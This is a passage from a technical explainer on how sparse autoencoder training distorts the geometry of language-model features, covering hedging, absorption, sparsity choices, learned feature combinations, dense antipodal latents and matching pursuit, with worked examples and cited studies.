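The gradient for d₂ contributes the same amount. After a small step of size η, the overlap is therefore approximately

ρ − 2ηρ‖z₁d₁ − z₂d₂‖²

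A squared length cannot be negative, so the step moves ρ towards zero whether ρ is positive or negative. In the example with values 3 and 2, the squared length is 10.6, and a step of size 0.001 reduces the overlap from 0.2 to about 0.196. This effect occurs only on inputs where both latents are active, so it is strongest for latents that are often active together.

The calculation holds for any h, so it does not depend on how the language model stores its features. Suppose the model stores two features with an inner product of 0.2. Even if a tied SAE started with those directions, training on inputs that contain both features would make the SAE's directions closer to perpendicular.

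The proof covers a single small step with two active latents. The Pythia SAEs had about 40 active latents and a more complicated training algorithm, but they showed the same tendency.

Other designs can tolerate overlap. A bias can subtract the average amount that other latents add to a latent's reading. Shortening the encoder vector can also correct the reading. If other latents add a quarter of the latent's own value on average, the vector can be scaled by 1/1.25 = 0.8. The toy models shortened their feature directions for the same reason when correlated features were 60° apart. On Pythia, the learned biases and encoder lengths closely matched what Costa and Tolooshams predicted from the overlaps.

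An untied encoder has the most freedom. For the two latents above, it can use

w₁ = (d₁ − ρd₂)/(1 − ρ²)

This vector has an inner product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, so it measures the first latent without interference from the second, however much d₁ and d₂ overlap. The best vector depends on which other latents are active, so a fixed encoder can only approximate it. An untied SAE can therefore preserve overlap that exists in the language model, but it can also add overlap that the model doesn't have.

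### Too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than features mixes correlated features. This mixing, which they call feature hedging, resembles the collapse of correlated features in the toy model.

Their simplest experiment used an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with value 1 when active. The latent mainly represented f₁. When the features were independent, it contained no f₂. It picked up a positive component of f₂ when f₂ was more common with f₁ than without it, and a negative component when f₂ was less common with f₁.

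A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent has value 1 when f₁ is active and 0 otherwise. The squared error is smallest if the SAE outputs the average activation in each case. Without f₁, that average is P(f₂ | no f₁)f₂, which the decoder's bias can supply. With f₁, it is f₁ + P(f₂ | f₁)f₂. The latent has to supply the difference, so its direction is proportional to

f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)]f₂

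This formula gives the right sign in all four of their cases:

| Relationship | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Predicted amount of f₂ | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No f₂ |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive, if the sparsity penalty was weak |
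| Anticorrelated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only in the positively correlated case, where a latent containing some f₂ would also fire on inputs with f₂ alone. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly, whether they were positively correlated or anticorrelated.

Language models have far too many features to repeat this test directly, so Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the further training should remove those parts, changing the old latents' directions along the new ones. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for 64 random directions.

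The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536. The random baseline may be too lenient, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and ordinary drift during training could follow the same directions as the new latents without any hedging. The decline with width is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small effect that remains in the widest SAEs.

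Widening an SAE causes a different problem, called absorption. Suppose a "Detroit" feature occurs only when a "US city" feature does. A wide SAE can use one fewer active latent on Detroit by switching off the "US city" latent and letting the "Detroit" latent represent both features. If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and are never active together, even though the features often occur together.

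### Too few active latents

An SAE can also mix correlated features when it has enough latents but can use too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four.

An SAE with an average of two active latents per input learned all five features. The researchers then started another SAE at this correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features gained a positive component of the shared feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these components became negative.

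Mixing reduces the error because the SAE has to leave out some active features. If a latent for one feature also contains part of a correlated feature, it can partly reconstruct the correlated feature when the SAE leaves that feature out. In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the SAE could use only five latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore choose the trained SAE over the correct one.

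This distortion can look like the geometry the toy models predict. The original features were perpendicular, but the SAE gave positively correlated features positive overlap and anticorrelated features negative overlap. An SAE that is too sparse could therefore show slight signs of opposite directions among mutually exclusive features, even if the language model stores those features perpendicularly.

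Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but less of it. With 18 active latents, many of the 50 directions were still correct, whereas with five, mixing affected every latent. An SAE that began training with too many active latents recovered once the number fell to 11, but one that began with too few did not fully recover.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the number of active latents that gives the lowest average absolute cosine similarity between latents. In their toy model, this identified the correct number. For Gemma 2 2B, it picked SAEs that also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a known property. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. But an SAE chosen because its latents overlap little cannot be used to show that the language model's features overlap little.

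### Common combinations

A sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. The earlier toy model with two exclusive pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), is a simple example. One feature from each pair was active on every input, and each pair had its own line.

The researchers also trained SAEs on this toy model's two-dimensional activations. The SAEs mostly learned combinations such as x₁ + y₁, at 45° to the original features. When the two active features always had the same value, these combinations arguably described the data better than the original features did, because only four combinations occurred. But the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly when the two values were independent.

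The training loss explains this, because it included a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. If the active features have values a and b, latents along the original lines have a total value of a + b. Latents along the diagonals have values of (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which add up to √2 times the larger of a and b. For independent values between 0 and 1, the average total is 1 for the original lines and 0.94 for the diagonals. Both sets of latents reconstruct every input exactly, so the diagonal latents have a slightly lower loss. If a and b are always equal, their total is 29% lower.

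Inputs with only one active feature favor the original directions, because representing a single feature with combinations takes two diagonal latents. If 75% of inputs contain just one feature, the average totals are 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the combinations. In experiments with this mixture, more SAEs found the original features, but some still learned combinations, probably because training had stopped at a worse solution.

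The angles between the latents do not reveal the mistake, because the original features and the combinations both form two antipodal pairs on perpendicular lines. The researchers also tried penalizing cosine similarity between latents, but this did not help because such a penalty cannot distinguish two solutions with identical angles.

In language models, wider SAEs seem to learn more combinations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The second SAE approximated each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance among the directions. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. The second SAE's latents also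 resembled those of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

When SAE latents represent combinations of features, they can form clusters of related latents even if the underlying features are all perpendicular. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for colours and shapes, and an SAE has latents for "blue square" and "blue circle". The two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share "blue", although no single object can activate both. Similar directions therefore do not show that two latents are active together.

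### Two halves of one feature

Most latents are active on few tokens, but some are active on a large share of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of them form antipodal pairs, which looks like the arrangement of mutually exclusive features in the toy models.

To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other one. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the highest product. It is close to 1 if another latent is opposite in both respects. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two nearly identical latents would also get a high score, but Sun and colleagues did not find any.)

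A simple explanation for antipodal pairs is that a latent's value cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. For example, the combined value of one antipodal pair in Gemma 2 2B closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is more natural to call this pair a single signed feature than two mutually exclusive ones.

Other pairs are harder to interpret. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the pair's line, then had a language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. Its judgements were unclear 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 71% of the time when they came from other texts. This pair is therefore unlikely to represent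 two exclusive concepts with fixed meanings.

The dense directions do not seem to be artefacts of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations in layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

This test shows that the activations contain these lines, but not whether a line holds one signed feature or two exclusive ones. The toy model stores an exclusive pair as the single number x₁ − x₂, so the activations can look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require examining how later layers use the line. If those layers respond smoothly to the signed value, the line probably holds one feature. If separate neurons respond to the positive and negative sides and have unrelated effects, two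 exclusive features are more plausible.

### Similar directions and similar activity

Researchers often compare latents by their decoder directions because this takes less compute than comparing their activity on a large body of text. Leask and colleagues tested whether the two comparisons agree, using SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Among pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, direction similarity and activity similarity had an R² of 0.87.

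Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that neither kind of similarity constrains the other, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. The proof consists of two examples:

- All activations lie along one direction, with varying strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, and another fires when it is above 2. They have the same direction but are never active together.
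- All activations are multiples of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has direction g₁, the other has direction g₂, and both always have the same value. They are perpendicular but always active together.

The two results are compatible because the proof shows that such latents are possible, while the measurement describes pairs that occurred in two particular SAEs. Each pair had one latent from each SAE, and a high cosine similarity often meant that both SAEs had found the same feature. For example, the latents in one pair with a similarity of 0.99 responded strongly to the same inputs.

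The R² of 0.87 therefore supports using directions to match latents between SAEs. It provides little information about different features within one SAE, most of which have similarities well below 0.5. For these, researchers need to measure both direction and activity. Effective interference alone would not distinguish the two examples in the proof. It is zero in both, because the latents never occur together in one and their directions do not overlap in the other.

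A latent's direction is also an imperfect guide to its effect on the language model. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two nearly parallel latents can, to a first approximation, have opposite effects on the output. This happens if later layers respond only to the small difference between the latents and not to the large component they share.

### Perpendicular only when active together

Some of these distortions come from reading all latents at once, which counts their overlap twice. One remedy is to make latents perpendicular only where they would otherwise interfere. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, do this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time:

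1. Choose the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Choose the next latent in the same way, using only what is left, and repeat.

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction of the latent just chosen, so the next latent has to capture a different part of the input. Latents that are never active on the same input can still have overlapping directions.

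For example, suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 1). Projecting the activation onto both directions at once gives values of 3 and 2.6, which count the overlap twice, so the reconstruction has a squared error of 3.6. Matching pursuit starts with the first latent, gives it a value of 3, and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 1). It then gives the second latent a value of 0.8, which reduces the squared error to 0.36.

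But the values are still wrong. The exact combination is 2.25 of the first direction and 1.25 of the second, so matching pursuit assigns too large a value to the latent it chooses first. After the second step, the remainder is also no longer perpendicular to the first latent. The algorithm guarantees that the remainder is perpendicular only to the most recently chosen latent, though *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that it is often nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones too.

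The paper formally defines conditional orthogonality by level in a hierarchy. Concepts at different levels, such as "animal" and "bird", must be perpendicular, but concepts at the same level, such as "bird" and "mammal", can overlap. This definition agrees with "perpendicular when active together" if concepts at the same level exclude each other, but not if they can occur together, such as a colour and a shape in the same text. Of the SAEs compared on synthetic hierarchies, only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved the intended structure both within and between levels.

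All such remedies assume that features that occur together are perpendicular. This holds in the 2022 toy models when they have enough dimensions, but not in the narrow word models, where related words overlap and help reconstruct one another. If language models resemble the word models, a method that removes overlap between co-active latents would erase the pattern researchers want to measure.

### Which readings survive

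Evidence from an SAE is strongest when the same structure can be found without the SAE. The circles of days and months meet this standard because they also appear in the activations and affect larger models' answers to calendar questions. The dense lines in Gemma 2 2B also have some independent support, because removing them from the activations stopped most dense latents from forming.

The general link between latents' directions and their co-occurrence also holds up, but it is much less clear whether the language model's features follow the same pattern. An untied encoder, hedging and combinations of features can all give related latents similar directions, while tied weights can hide overlap that exists in the model.

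The angle between two particular latents is the least reliable evidence of feature geometry. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on the same Pythia activations from different starting points. The overall patterns of overlap and interference were stable, but only 31% of latents in one of the four SAE designs had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with 61% in the most consistent design. An angle is more convincing if it recurs across training runs, SAE widths and sparsity settings, and in both tied and untied SAEs.

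Researchers can estimate a feature's direction without an SAE if they can label the property it represents. They subtract the average activation for texts without the property from the average for texts with it. On ordinary text, this estimate has the same flaw as a hedging latent, since it contains any correlated feature in proportion to P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁). Researchers can make this difference zero by choosing texts in which the second property is equally common with and without the first. Estimating both directions from such balanced texts would test whether two correlated features overlap in the model itself.
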